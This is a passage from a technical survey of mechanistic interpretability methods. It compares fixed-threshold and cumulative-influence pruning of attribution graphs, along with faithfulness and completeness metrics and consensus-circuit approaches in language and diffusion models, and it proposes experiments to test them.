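If a method underestimates every effect in a layer by the same factor, ranking each layer separately removes the error, because the factor cancels within the layer. Ranking all layers together leaves the scores in early layers too low relative to those in late layers.

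Influence scores have a different bias, against nodes many steps from the output. The random walk that defines influence stops at error nodes. If each step back has a 15% chance of reaching one, at most about 52% of walks are still running after four steps. An early feature that acts through a long chain therefore loses influence to reconstruction error at each step. It can fall below the cutoff because the transcoders along the way were poor, even if the model relies on it.

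### Stranded nodes

A node can survive the node cut and still have no connection to the output. Under fixed thresholds, this can happen because a node's effect is roughly the sum of the effects along its outgoing edges. Marks and colleagues usually set the node threshold at ten times the edge threshold. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, a node with an effect of 0.12 passes, but if it acts through 15 equal edges, each has an effect of 0.008 and fails. A node can lose all its edges this way only if it has more than ten. For the circuit that predicts "to" before an infinitive, the ratio was 250 to one, so a node would lose all its edges this way only if it had more than 250.

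Stranding can also happen before the edge cut. Suppose a feature with an effect of 0.3 acts entirely through five others, each with an effect of 0.06. All five edges would pass an edge threshold of 0.01, but the five intermediate features fail the node threshold and are removed along with their edges. The first feature stays in the graph without any of the paths through which it acts.

Ameisen and colleagues' edge score reduces the problem because it weights each edge by the influence of the node it leads to. A node's influence equals the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so cutting all of them removes that amount from the total edge score. Since the cut removes at most 2% of the total, the nodes it disconnects from the output can together hold at most 2% of the influence. The same limit applies to nodes that lose all their inputs, because the scores of a node's incoming edges also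 add up to its influence. The number of disconnected nodes has no comparable limit, so two hundred features with 0.01% of the influence each could all lose their connections.

This limit applies only to the edge cut. The node cut comes first, and like a fixed threshold, it can remove all the weak nodes through which an influential feature acts. When the algorithm recalculates influence, that feature scores zero, and so does every edge leading into it. A feature whose input came from hundreds of weak nodes can likewise lose all its causes. It then looks like a starting point of the computation, although the model computed it from earlier information.

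Software can remove stranded nodes afterwards. Liu and colleagues delete nodes without outgoing edges, which can create new dead ends unless the step is repeated. Tan and colleagues search backward from the final token at the last layer and keep only nodes with a path to that point, which removes a whole dead-end chain at once. They don't check that a path begins at an input token, so a retained chain can still start partway through the model. The pruning algorithm in *DifFRACT* has no clean-up step after it cuts edges.

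Clean-up makes a graph tidier but doesn't restore what pruning removed. If an important feature acts through many weak routes and pruning removes them, clean-up then deletes the feature too, which makes the loss harder to notice.

### Comparing graphs across prompts

With a fixed cut, one prompt may have a larger graph than another only because its effects are stronger. In the FLUX.1[dev] experiments, six of the 20 targets were barely active at the first noise level, with inputs of 2.0 to 4.7, compared with 10.9 to 51.4 for the other fourteen. *DifFRACT* reports that these six had small graphs, which is what a fixed cut of 0.001 would produce, but it doesn't test the cause. Far more of the weight in these graphs also came from the image stream. Including them raised the average image share at that noise level from 11.8% to 22.1%.

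With a cumulative share, a larger graph means that influence is spread over more nodes, but which of two graphs is larger can depend on the share. Suppose graph X has one node with 80% of the influence and 100 nodes with 0.2% each, while graph Y has 20 nodes with 5% each:

| Share | Nodes kept in X | Nodes kept in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 16 |
| 95% | 76 | 19 |

At 80%, a researcher would conclude that Y involves a broader computation than X, and at 95% they would conclude the opposite. Both counts are correct, but a single setting can't describe the whole distribution.

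The choice of pruning rule affects studies that use graph statistics as data. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used these statistics to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning. They built an attribution graph for each reasoning step of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and pruned it to a share of the influence (they give 80% as an example). They then trained a classifier to predict whether the step was correct. The classifier's inputs include the number of nodes left, their average influence and activation, the density of the graph, and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output.

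The classifier did better than methods that look only at the model's output probabilities or internal activations. The scores below are the chance, in percent, that a method rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one:

| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Grade-school word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |
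| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |

Zhao and colleagues tried other classifiers, trained the transcoders on additional data, and traced the graph from the end of the previous step instead of the current one. The last change lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 86.0. They don't report varying the pruning share, so the results don't show how much the signal depends on it.

In another experiment, removing all the measures of graph structure, such as density and path length, lowered the arithmetic score only to 90.9. Removing the statistics on node influence and activation lowered it to 88.3, and removing the overall counts and output probabilities lowered it to 89.6. So the measures most sensitive to stranded nodes and broken paths add little that the others don't. This is only a partial answer, because the other two groups also contain quantities calculated after pruning. Changing the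 share would do no harm if it shifted every graph in the same way, because the researchers could retrain the classifier, but it could change what the classifier learns if it reversed the order of graphs, as with X and Y.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a long or missing path from the prompt to the output may mean that the model is ignoring its instructions. But pruning can also break the path when a token acts through many weak routes, so path length needs particularly careful interpretation.

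Node counts in this study also depend on a limit set before pruning. The transcoders allow up to 128 active features per token in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 per token, but the whole graph can include at most 4,096 features. If every token in a 100-token text reached the maximum, the graph would include about 1% of the active features, and the cumulative-influence share would apply only to that 1%.

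The total number of active features, which the researchers count before pruning, is among the most predictive statistics. With a fixed maximum for each token, this number should mostly depend on the length of the text. Length could be related to errors because the dataset cuts off each chain of reasoning after its first mistake, so an incorrect step is always the last in its chain. Longer expressions also produce more mistakes. The classifier kept its advantage when the researchers compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, so differences in problem size can't explain all of its success, but that comparison doesn't control for how far into the solution a step comes.

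Pruning can also affect a statistic calculated as a remainder. Tan and colleagues divided the relevance of the final token at each layer into contributions from the special token that begins the text, contributions from other tokens, and a remainder they call self bias. Across 23 failures, excluding the special token's contribution, self bias made up about 73% of the total in early layers and about half in later ones. They conclude that early layers depend mainly on biases tied to the token's position. But they calculated the contributions from graph edges, so self bias also includes the relevance of any deleted edge. The node threshold of 0.01 probably removes more in early layers, where relevance is lower, so part of the early self bias may be context that pruning deleted.

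The shift from text to image in *DifFRACT* is better supported. It is based mainly on a comparison of edge weights, which change less than node counts when a cut removes many weak edges, and the separate quotas keep the weaker stream from being pruned entirely. An intervention that doesn't rely on the pruned graph's statistics also supports it. Suppressing a group of text features for "cat" during the first two denoising steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never did.

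## Whether the scores used for pruning predict real effects

Both pruning rules start from a ranking of nodes, and neither can correct a bad ranking. Researchers test a ranking by checking whether ablating high-scoring nodes in the original model causes the largest changes.

### Gradient estimates and exact effects

Marks and colleagues compared their estimates with exact indirect effects on 30 inputs from the task of agreement across a relative clause. They measured the exact effects by patching SAE features and error nodes at individual token positions. Attribution patching was accurate for most of Pythia-70M but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients considerably reduced these underestimates.

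The problem in the first MLP may arise because its SAE has only about five active features per token, compared with 69 to 160 in later MLPs. Each feature therefore accounts for a large part of the activation, and replacing it moves the model far from the point where attribution patching measures the slope. This wouldn't explain the problem in the early residual stream, where the SAEs have about as many active features per token as in most later layers.

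The comparison covers single nodes on single inputs, whereas the pruning rule uses averages over a dataset. Averaging reduces random errors, since the average of 100 independent errors is typically a tenth the size of one, but it doesn't reduce errors that are all in the same direction, such as the underestimates in the early layers. The comparison also leaves out edge scores, which depend on a second gradient and could have their own errors.

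Small errors matter mostly near the threshold. Suppose again that the k-th strongest node has an effect of 2/k, so a threshold of 0.1 should keep 20 nodes. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.03, the top 15 nodes will still be kept, but any of those ranked 16 to 20 could be wrongly dropped, and any of those ranked 21 to 28 could be wrongly kept.

Estimates may also be least informative among low-scoring items. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated-gradients scores for tokens with the effects of ablating them, using Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests that most tokens score so low that noise largely determines their order. The study tested tokens rather than features, but a feature graph also has many low-scoring candidates, and a threshold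 that keeps more than the strongest few has to distinguish among them.

### Influence and ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence score on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved. They then correlated the logarithm of this change with the logarithms of the feature's influence, the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and its activation. Influence predicted the change best, followed by direct edge weight and then activation.

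This supports counting all of a feature's paths to the output. But the test did not include a gradient estimate of the total effect, the score Marks and colleagues use, so it doesn't show which of the two pruning rules ranks features better.

A second test covered influence between features. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and recorded how much the activations of later features changed, as a fraction of their original values. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of this change averaged 0.72. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Few pairs of features had a large influence but a negligible effect, or the reverse.

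The method itself produces some of this agreement. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so removing its contribution from each layer during a normal forward pass could count the same effect more than once. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Under these conditions, a direct connection between two features is a fixed linear weight, so the ablation is almost certain to confirm it. The test is more informative about effects that pass through intermediate features, but the correlation of 0.72 combines these with direct effects.

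*DifFRACT* ran a less restricted test on FLUX.1[schnell]. In each of 86 graphs, it selected the 30 features with the most total influence on other features. It removed each feature at its own position, let the rest of the original model respond, and measured how the inputs to the other 29 changed. Each graph therefore provided up to 870 ordered pairs:

| Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation | Range across graphs | Mean Pearson correlation |
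|---|---|---|---|
| Image targets | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text targets | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

The Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few pairs with very large influence, whose effects the graphs predict well. The Spearman correlation weights every pair's rank equally, and the ranking is much less reliable among weak and medium pairs. Pairs with similar influence can differ in their actual effects by a factor of ten or more, and *DifFRACT* attributes the order of such pairs to noise.

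Part of this scatter could arise because influence is a share of a feature's input, while *DifFRACT* compares it with the raw change in that input. If two features each get 10% of their input from the same source, and one has ten times as much total input, ablating the source should change that feature's input ten times as much. Ameisen and colleagues divide the change by the original activation, which removes much of this difference, so the two papers' correlations are not directly comparable.

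The scatter is a reason to doubt the ranking of nodes near the pruning cutoff, but it doesn't show how accurate that ranking is, because the weak pairs only connect the 30 most influential features. The cutoff in a typical image graph comes after about 300 nodes. The ranking there could be less accurate than the pairs suggest, because the influences are smaller and closer together. It could also be more accurate, since a node's influence on the output adds up many paths and some of their errors may cancel.

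The reliability of influence also varies between models and between stages of denoising. In the same test, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.62 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.58 for SD3.5-medium. Over the course of denoising, it rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in FLUX.1[dev] and fell from 0.68 to 0.50 in SD3.5-medium. Pruning to the same 80% share of influence can therefore use a more accurate ranking at one step than at another.

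Other tests have looked mainly at strong connections or large components. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared edge weights with the effects of interventions in 300 conversations. It increased a source feature at every token of one conversational turn and measured the change in the target's input. The weights agreed substantially with the measured changes, but the test used only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph.

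*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scored interactions between whole model components, then subtracted a component's output from the inputs to later attention or MLP blocks and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Across 156 interventions on Pythia-6.9B, the within-layer Spearman correlation between scores and effects was 0.86 for inputs to attention and 0.90 for inputs to MLPs. But the scores and effects span four to five orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, the correlation can be high even if the scores are poor at ordering components of nearly equal importance, and a cutoff requires ordering those correctly.

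### Effects missing from the graph

An attribution graph describes a modified version of the model, so its influence scores can be wrong about the original model even when the arithmetic is exact. Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference by making the same small changes in both versions and comparing how later activations shifted. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

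The errors compound over further layers, and the size of the movement diverges more than its direction. Larger dictionaries made this worse, even though they reconstruct the activations better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect freezing the normalization denominators causes much of the error in size. The original model rescales its activations after a change, while the modified version keeps the old scale.

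Compounding errors matter most for features that act through long chains of connections. Each connection in the graph may be fairly accurate, but the estimate of an early feature's total effect on the output can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

Because the graph freezes attention, influence scores also miss features that matter mainly by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. They found through interventions that three features active on correct answers played a crucial role, but the graph did not show how the model identified the correct option. Ablation tests that freeze attention patterns miss such effects too.

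Marks and colleagues calculate gradients through the original attention mechanism, so their node scores can include these effects. Their scores can also cover features that are inactive on the clean input. If a feature has a value of 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", patching changes it by 3, which can have a large effect. An attribution graph for "The teacher" would normally have no node for that feature, because a ranking of active features can't include it. The model may still depend on the feature being inactive, as when features for a familiar name suppress a "can't answer" feature.

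### Features that matter together

Pruning by the effects of single nodes can produce a poor circuit even when those effects are exact, because pruning removes many nodes at once. Suppose two features, P and Q, each have an activation of 1 and feed a unit whose output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so each has an effect of 0. A fixed effect threshold therefore removes both, and the output falls to 0.

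Integrated gradients doesn't help here. As P moves from 1 to 0 with Q still active, the sum stays at or above the cap, so the slope is zero until the end. The estimate accurately measures the effect of removing P alone, but choosing the circuit requires knowing the effect of removing both. By contrast, if the unit is a node in an attribution graph, each feature supplies half of its input and receives half of its influence, so cumulative-influence pruning may well keep both.

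The opposite case is a unit that is active only when both features are present. Removing either feature eliminates the output, so each is scored as responsible for all of it. A fixed threshold correctly keeps both, but their effects add up to twice the output. Both cases can occur without any estimation error, because a separate score for each node can't describe how the nodes combine.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that such interactions complicate ablation in practice. It traces language-model predictions to individual MLP neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of an attention head). Removing more of the highest-ranked components did not always change more predictions, because the remaining components computed something different after each removal.

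A learned mask selects features together instead of scoring each one separately. Each feature gets a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves its activation unchanged and 0 replaces it with a fixed value such as its average. An optimiser adjusts all the values at once to keep the output close to the full model's while using as few features as possible. Training gradually pushes each value towards 0 or 1, and the features that end at 1 form the circuit.

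In the example with P and Q, a mask that starts with both features active can remove one without losing any output, but it then has to keep the other. The resulting one-feature circuit reproduces the output perfectly, whereas the fixed effect threshold gives an empty circuit. For a given number of nodes, a mask can therefore produce a more faithful circuit than a ranking of individual effects.

But the mask's circuit doesn't fully explain the output, since the model uses both P and Q. If the mask keeps P, then ablating P from the full model leaves the output unchanged because Q is still there. The same can happen with any group of features that have similar effects, when the penalty on circuit size leads the mask to keep one feature instead of the whole group. Optimisation could also find a combination of features that produces the right output in the masked model but contributes little in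 the original model.

A high faithfulness score for a learned mask therefore needs support from a second test, such as ablating its circuit in the full model on new examples. Masks also have to be trained again for each task, but they are still useful for comparison because they can show that a much smaller set of features would have produced the same output. If a ranking needs 500 features to match the faithfulness of a 50-feature mask, the size of the ranking's circuit partly reflects poor selection, redundancy or both.

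### Why faithfulness and graph completeness don't compare

Faithfulness requires running an ablated model, while the graph completeness score reuses the influence values that determined which nodes to keep.

That reuse gives influence-based pruning an advantage. A node's influence is the sum of its outgoing edge scores, which is also the amount that deleting it takes out of the completeness formula's numerator. If every node keeps its influence from the full graph, then

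completeness = 1 − (influence of error nodes + influence of deleted nodes) / Σ_t influence(t)

with t running over features and logits as before. For a given number of nodes, the highest possible score comes from keeping the non-error nodes with the most influence. No ranking by effect, or even by exact ablation, could do better on this measure.

In the small graph with features A, B, C and D, the denominator of the completeness score is 1 for the logit plus 1.3125 for the features. Deleting C gives a completeness of 1 − 0.125/2.3125, or about 0.95, and deleting D gives about 0.86. If paths also stop at the deleted node, as they do when Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, the scores fall to 0.94 and 0.84. The influence cut, which deletes C, has higher completeness under both calculations, despite its worse faithfulness.

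Faithfulness similarly favours effect scores, because they estimate changes in the output measure that faithfulness uses. But a circuit that contains all the nodes with the largest estimated effects can still fail a faithfulness test, because the estimates can be wrong, the nodes can interact, or the test sentences can differ from those used to find the circuit.

Error nodes can raise a circuit's faithfulness, but they count against the graph completeness score.

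A faithfulness of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.8 do not mean that two circuits explain equal amounts, because the two scores treat error nodes differently. Suppose a dictionary's features reconstruct nothing, so its error nodes hold the entire activations. In Pythia-70M, keeping the 19 error nodes at each token position would reproduce the model perfectly, giving a faithfulness of 1 with no readable features. In an attribution graph built from an equally useless transcoder, almost all the input would come from error nodes, so the completeness score would be close to zero.

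### The closest published comparison

No published study appears to have pruned the same sparse-feature graph by both rules, kept the same number of nodes each time, and ablated the rest. Tan and colleagues offer both kinds of pruning, but for graphs of whole activation vectors and without such a test.

Oskin comes closest, using neurons and attention channels instead of learned features. The method first adds the components that contribute most to the predicted token's logit, largest first, until they account for 90% of the net total. For each neuron in the set, it then adds the earlier components that supply 90% of that neuron's input, and repeats this until no neurons are left to trace. It does not trace attention channels further.

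Oskin compared this graph with a set of the same size containing the components with the largest direct contributions to the logit. The test kept one of the two sets, replaced every other component, and checked whether the model still predicted the same token. With 28 predictions, the graph preserved 54% and the direct ranking 32%. With 150 predictions, the result reversed:

| Model | Graph traced backwards | Ranking by direct contribution |
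|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model trained for the study | 60% | 65% |
| Same design with a sigmoid activation function | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | 65% | 87% |

The margin of error is about 19 percentage points for 28 predictions and 8 points for 150, so the early lead could easily have been chance. The five-point difference in the first row could also be chance, but the other two differences are less likely to be.

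These results show that tracing causes backwards doesn't automatically produce a better circuit, but they don't settle the comparison between effect thresholds and cumulative influence. Much as Liu and colleagues' rule does, Oskin's graph keeps the main inputs to every neuron it reaches, however little that neuron affects the output. The competing set ignores indirect effects. Oskin describes ranking by total influence along all paths as the natural next version of the experiment.

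Oskin also tried removing the traced graph and leaving everything else in place. Removing a graph of 56 components changed the prediction in 95% of cases, and removing graphs of 122 to 720 components changed it every time. This confirms that the graphs contain components the model needs, but it can't be used to rank the larger graphs. Keeping the graph and removing everything else is a harder test and more useful for comparing pruning rules.

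Much smaller sets can sometimes pass a test of this kind. Oskin searched directly for sufficient sets in the GPT-2-style model and found that eight components could produce the original token with every other component at that position set to zero. Eight random components did so on none of 115 predictions. This test ablates components at one position, so the result isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the table, but it shows that a large traced graph can contain many components that are unnecessary for a prediction.

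The same study shows how much the choice between signed and absolute values can matter. Across 18 models, the total contribution against the predicted token was a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. At that ratio, if the net is 1, the positive contributions add up to 8 and the negative ones to −7, so 90% of the net is 0.9 and 90% of the absolute total of 15 is 13.5. Reaching 90% of the net took dozens of components, while reaching 90% of the absolute total took between 3,000 and 200,000.

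Cumulative influence uses absolute values too, so cancellation could also enlarge its graphs. The size of this effect in sparse-feature graphs is unknown, but it may be smaller than in neuron graphs if features combine contributions that neurons keep separate.

### How to test the two rules directly

A direct test has to separate the choice of score from the cutoff rule. If a fixed threshold and a cumulative cutoff use the same score and keep the same number of nodes, they keep the same nodes. Matching circuit sizes on each prompt therefore compares effect scores with influence scores, but it can't compare fixed thresholds with cumulative shares.

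The first experiment would compare the scores:

1. Choose a model, a dictionary and a few hundred prompts with a clear pair of answers, and build the full graph for each prompt.
2. Rank the same features twice, by estimated effect on the difference between the two answers' logits and by influence on that difference.
3. Keep the top 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 features from each ranking.
4. Ablate all the other features in the original model, let its attention patterns respond, and calculate faithfulness.
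5. Repeat the test with random features and with a learned mask of the same size.

Several budgets are necessary because one ranking may be better for small circuits and the other for large ones. Both rankings also need the same treatment of error nodes. Keeping all the error nodes in one run and ablating them all in another would show how much they contribute. The choice between zero and mean ablation has to match too, because Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method strongly affected faithfulness.

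The results should include the distance of faithfulness from 1 on each prompt, averaged across prompts, as well as the average faithfulness. Scores of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1, although neither circuit reproduces the model. Prompts with very small logit differences should be left out, because dividing by a small number makes faithfulness unstable. Tan and colleagues required a logit difference of more than 1 and noted that numerical precision alone can shift the difference by up to about 0.5.

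The sample also needs to be large. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether the model keeps its prediction, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 380 prompts when the true rate is near 50%. Testing both rankings on the same prompts would make smaller differences detectable.

A second experiment would compare the stopping rules using the same score for both. The threshold and the cumulative share would each be set to keep the same average number of nodes per prompt, say 100. The two rules would distribute those nodes differently across prompts, and ablation would show which rule makes better use of them.

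Faithfulness alone would still favour a ranking designed to preserve the output, so a fairer comparison would also test whether the circuit predicts the effect of changing part of the computation. In the small graph, setting B to zero raises L from 2 to 5, an increase of 3. The same intervention raises L from 2.5 to 4 in the circuit with A, B and C, an increase of 1.5, and from 1 to 4 in the circuit with A, B and D, an increase of 3. The second circuit, produced by the influence cut, reproduces the original output less accurately but predicts the intervention's effect exactly, because it keeps D, which supplies half of B's input.

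## How much a circuit depends on the threshold chosen

Researchers usually publish a circuit at one setting of the pruning thresholds, so readers can't tell which edges a slightly stricter setting would remove. *CIRCUS* (2026), by Swapnil Parekh, prunes the same attribution graph at several settings and keeps only the edges that survive all of them, which form a "consensus circuit".

### One graph at three settings

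The preprint uses Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with a set of 20 prompts that includes factual completions, arithmetic and trivia. It applies the pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues at three pairs of node and edge shares. These are the results for a representative run, where influence retained is the share of the full graph's total influence that remains after pruning:

| Node share, edge share | Edges | Influence retained |
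|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| 0.8, 0.98 (default) | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |

The last graph has 41 times as many edges as the first but retains only 0.15 more of the influence. The preprint's table labels the first setting loose and the last strict. These labels are reversed, because a lower share of influence keeps less of the graph.

The consensus circuit for this run has 625 edges and retains 0.78 of the influence. Across the 20 prompts, consensus circuits have between 625 and 1,288 edges and retain 0.83 on average.

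Parekh also tested whether the circuits identify parts of the model that matter, by corrupting the residual stream, restoring the clean values at chosen layers and token positions, and measuring how much the correct token's logit recovered. Restoring the consensus locations raised the logit by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random locations and 1.6 for a matched set. The logit recovered more with the consensus locations than with the random ones on 18 of 20 prompts (p = 0.0004), and more than with the matched set on 17. The preprint's summary table gives p = 0.0004 for the matched comparison, but a sign test with 17 wins out of 20 gives p = 0.0026.

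The result was weaker when the corruption used activations from other prompts. The consensus still had the highest average recovery, but it beat the random set on only 12 prompts and the matched set on 13, and neither count is statistically significant. Both tests restore whole activation vectors, so they can show that a circuit identifies important locations but not that its edges are correct.

The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reports different figures. The consensus is 28 times smaller than the union of all the settings, instead of 40 times, and retains 86% of the influence. Its advantage holds on 94% of prompts for Gemma and 95% for Llama. This version also uses low retained influence to flag doubtful model outputs for human review. Of the flags, 78% were correct (precision), and they caught 90% of the doubtful outputs (recall).

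### What agreement adds

In the representative run, the consensus graph has as many edges as the graph from the tightest setting, so the two are identical. The union of the three graphs has 25,478 edges, as many as the loosest graph alone. Each graph is therefore contained in the next looser one.

Several of the preprint's results follow from the circuits being nested. The consensus is the tightest setting's circuit, with 625 edges, and the union is the loosest setting's, with 25,478, about 40 times as many. Leaving out the tightest setting increases the consensus to 6,917 edges, while leaving out either of the others does not change it.

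The preprint also reports that the settings overlap little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.13, and concludes that the consensus is informative despite this disagreement. The Jaccard index is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either graph. For nested graphs, this is the number of edges in the smaller graph divided by the number in the larger. The three ratios are 0.09, 0.27 and 0.02, which average 0.13.

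Each edge also gets a stability score, the share of settings in which it survives. When the circuits are nested, this score is a coarse version of the edge's rank. The preprint suggests that influential edges found in only some settings may be alternative pathways, but they could just rank too low to survive the strictest setting.

The consensus retains 0.78 of the influence, while the 625 most influential edges in the union retain 0.73. The consensus is the result of influence pruning at the tight setting, so agreement can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that this setting removes weak nodes before it ranks edges. Its 625 edges connect only 61 nodes, so they probably form more complete paths than the strongest edges from a much larger graph.

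The consensus also depends on which settings go into it. A different set of three gives 887 edges, and a grid of 25 settings gives 180. Resampling the 25 settings gives a 95% interval of 180 to 265 edges. The interval can't go below 180 because leaving out a setting never removes edges from the consensus. The interval measures how much the edge count depends on the choice of settings, not uncertainty about the model's mechanism.

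In this run, then, agreement adds only a check that the tight graph's edges also survive looser pruning. That check could matter on other prompts, because a looser graph isn't guaranteed to contain all the edges of a tighter one. The algorithm ranks nodes once, on the full graph, so a lower node share always keeps a subset of the nodes kept at a higher share. But it rescales the inputs and scores the edges after the node cut, so an edge's score depends on which other nodes remain.

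Suppose a feature s supplies 0.1% of the input to feature t, and 100 weak features supply the rest. A tight node threshold keeps s, because s has influence through other paths, but deletes the 100 weak features. In the pruned graph, s supplies all of t's input, so the edge from s to t gets a high score. A looser node threshold keeps the 100 features, so the share from s stays at 0.1% and edge pruning may remove the edge. If it does, the smaller graph contains an edge that the larger one lacks. A consensus of the two graphs would delete that edge, which is reasonable because it scored high only after the other inputs to t were removed.

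### Fixed cuts and repeated measurement

When fixed thresholds are applied to a single set of scores, a higher threshold keeps a subset of what a lower one keeps. Under the rule of Marks and colleagues, an edge survives every setting only if its score exceeds the highest edge threshold and both of its nodes exceed the highest node threshold. The consensus graph, made up of what survives every setting, is therefore always one that a single pair of thresholds would produce. For the settings (0.1, 0.02) and (0.2, 0.01), it is the graph at (0.2, 0.02). Comparing settings can still show how quickly the graph shrinks as the thresholds rise.

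This doesn't hold for methods that remeasure effects after each deletion. ACDC, which finds circuits of attention heads and MLPs, tests edges one at a time and removes each one unless doing so would change the output by more than the threshold. Suppose that removing edge P changes the output by 0.05, removing edge Q changes nothing, and removing both changes it by 1. If ACDC considers P first, then with a threshold of 0.01 it keeps P and deletes Q. With a threshold of 0.1 it deletes P and keeps Q, because with P gone, removing Q would change the output too much. The two circuits share no edges, so their consensus is empty, although each nearly reproduces the output.

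### Agreement across data

Agreement between circuits is more informative when the runs differ in something besides how strict the threshold is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each extraction on three freshly sampled datasets.

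The circuits had different edges, but edges found only for rare tokens or only for common ones generally helped with the other tokens too. A core of edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. Comparing the groups' circuits identified a set of edges that worked across conditions, which a single run could not have done. Makou and colleagues did not test whether circuits of sparse features vary in the same way.

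In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) also look for agreement across data by running a circuit-finding method on random subsets of a dataset and keeping the components whose role is stable. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that the selected circuit will stay the same for up to a certain number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee does not cover a change in the pruning threshold or dictionary.

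Parekh, in *The Parliament in the Model*, describes *CIRCUS* as varying the attribution method, the examples and the threshold, but the *CIRCUS* preprint varies only the threshold. Varying all three would be a stronger test, because different methods and examples can change the order of the edges as well as the cutoff.

### Ways to choose a threshold

Marks et al. and Ameisen et al. set thresholds by hand to keep their graphs readable. When researchers choose a threshold this way, the number of nodes depends as much on the size of graph they wanted as on the model.

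A node budget makes that preference explicit. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, set budgets of 50 to 800 features per prompt, counting a feature again each time it appears at another position. They score features in CLTs by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, much as Marks and colleagues do. In one task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The average faithfulness was:

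| Features per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

A budget fixes the size of the graph, but the same budget can produce a good circuit for one prompt and a poor one for another. With 100 features on Gemma-2-2B, the standard deviation of faithfulness was 0.43, larger than the average.

The ranking method matters most when the circuit keeps few features. With 50 features on Llama-3.2-1B, the average divergence from the model's output fell from 1.33 to 1.22 when Chen and colleagues re-ranked features near the cutoff by how well they worked with those already selected. The simpler ranking reached about the same divergence with 75 features. From 400 features upwards, the main methods gave nearly the same results.

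A target score fixes a circuit's quality and lets its size vary, while a budget does the opposite. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) counts how many edges a model needs for its output to match the full model's within a set error. The allowed error is still a choice, but it means the same thing across pruning rules that use the same output measure and ablation method.

The target needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because faithfulness doesn't always rise as a circuit grows. In the small graph with features A, B, C and D, adding the features in order of effect size gives:

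| Features kept | L | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.50 |
| A, B | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 1.00 |

A alone would meet a target of at least 0.8, even though it overshoots the original output by half. Meeting a target between 0.8 and 1.2 would require all four features. A search that assumes a steady rise could also stop in the wrong place.

Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds and ruled out any for which another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the model's output. They picked one of the remaining thresholds for each model. Moving to the next threshold up or down, a factor of about 2.5, made the circuits two to three times larger or smaller, but it changed how well circuits for one frequency group worked on the others by at most 5.5 percentage points. Their conclusion about shared computation therefore depended much less on the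 threshold than circuit size did.

Reporting how closely circuits of many sizes match the full model avoids relying on a single threshold. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimate, for any given size, a subgraph that approximates the model's full output. Repeating this at many sizes shows how the match improves as the subgraph grows. They find two distinct phases of computation, which a circuit of one size could not reveal.

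The *CIRCUS* preprint reports enough figures to plot a rough curve of influence retained against number of edges. In its grid of 25 settings, the 180 edges found in every setting retain 0.72 of the influence. The 1,588 edges found in at least half the settings retain 0.82, and the 8,178 found in at least a fifth retain 0.90. Together with the three single settings, these points show that each tenfold increase in edges adds about 0.1 to the influence retained. With edges on a logarithmic scale, the curve has no obvious bend to suggest a natural cutoff.

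A curve of retained influence takes little compute, because every point comes from one attribution graph. A faithfulness curve requires a new ablation run at each size. Methods like ACDC also have to repeat their search at every threshold, so the total compute can be considerable. The full extraction by Makou and colleagues took about 736 GPU-hours.

### Training for sparse connections

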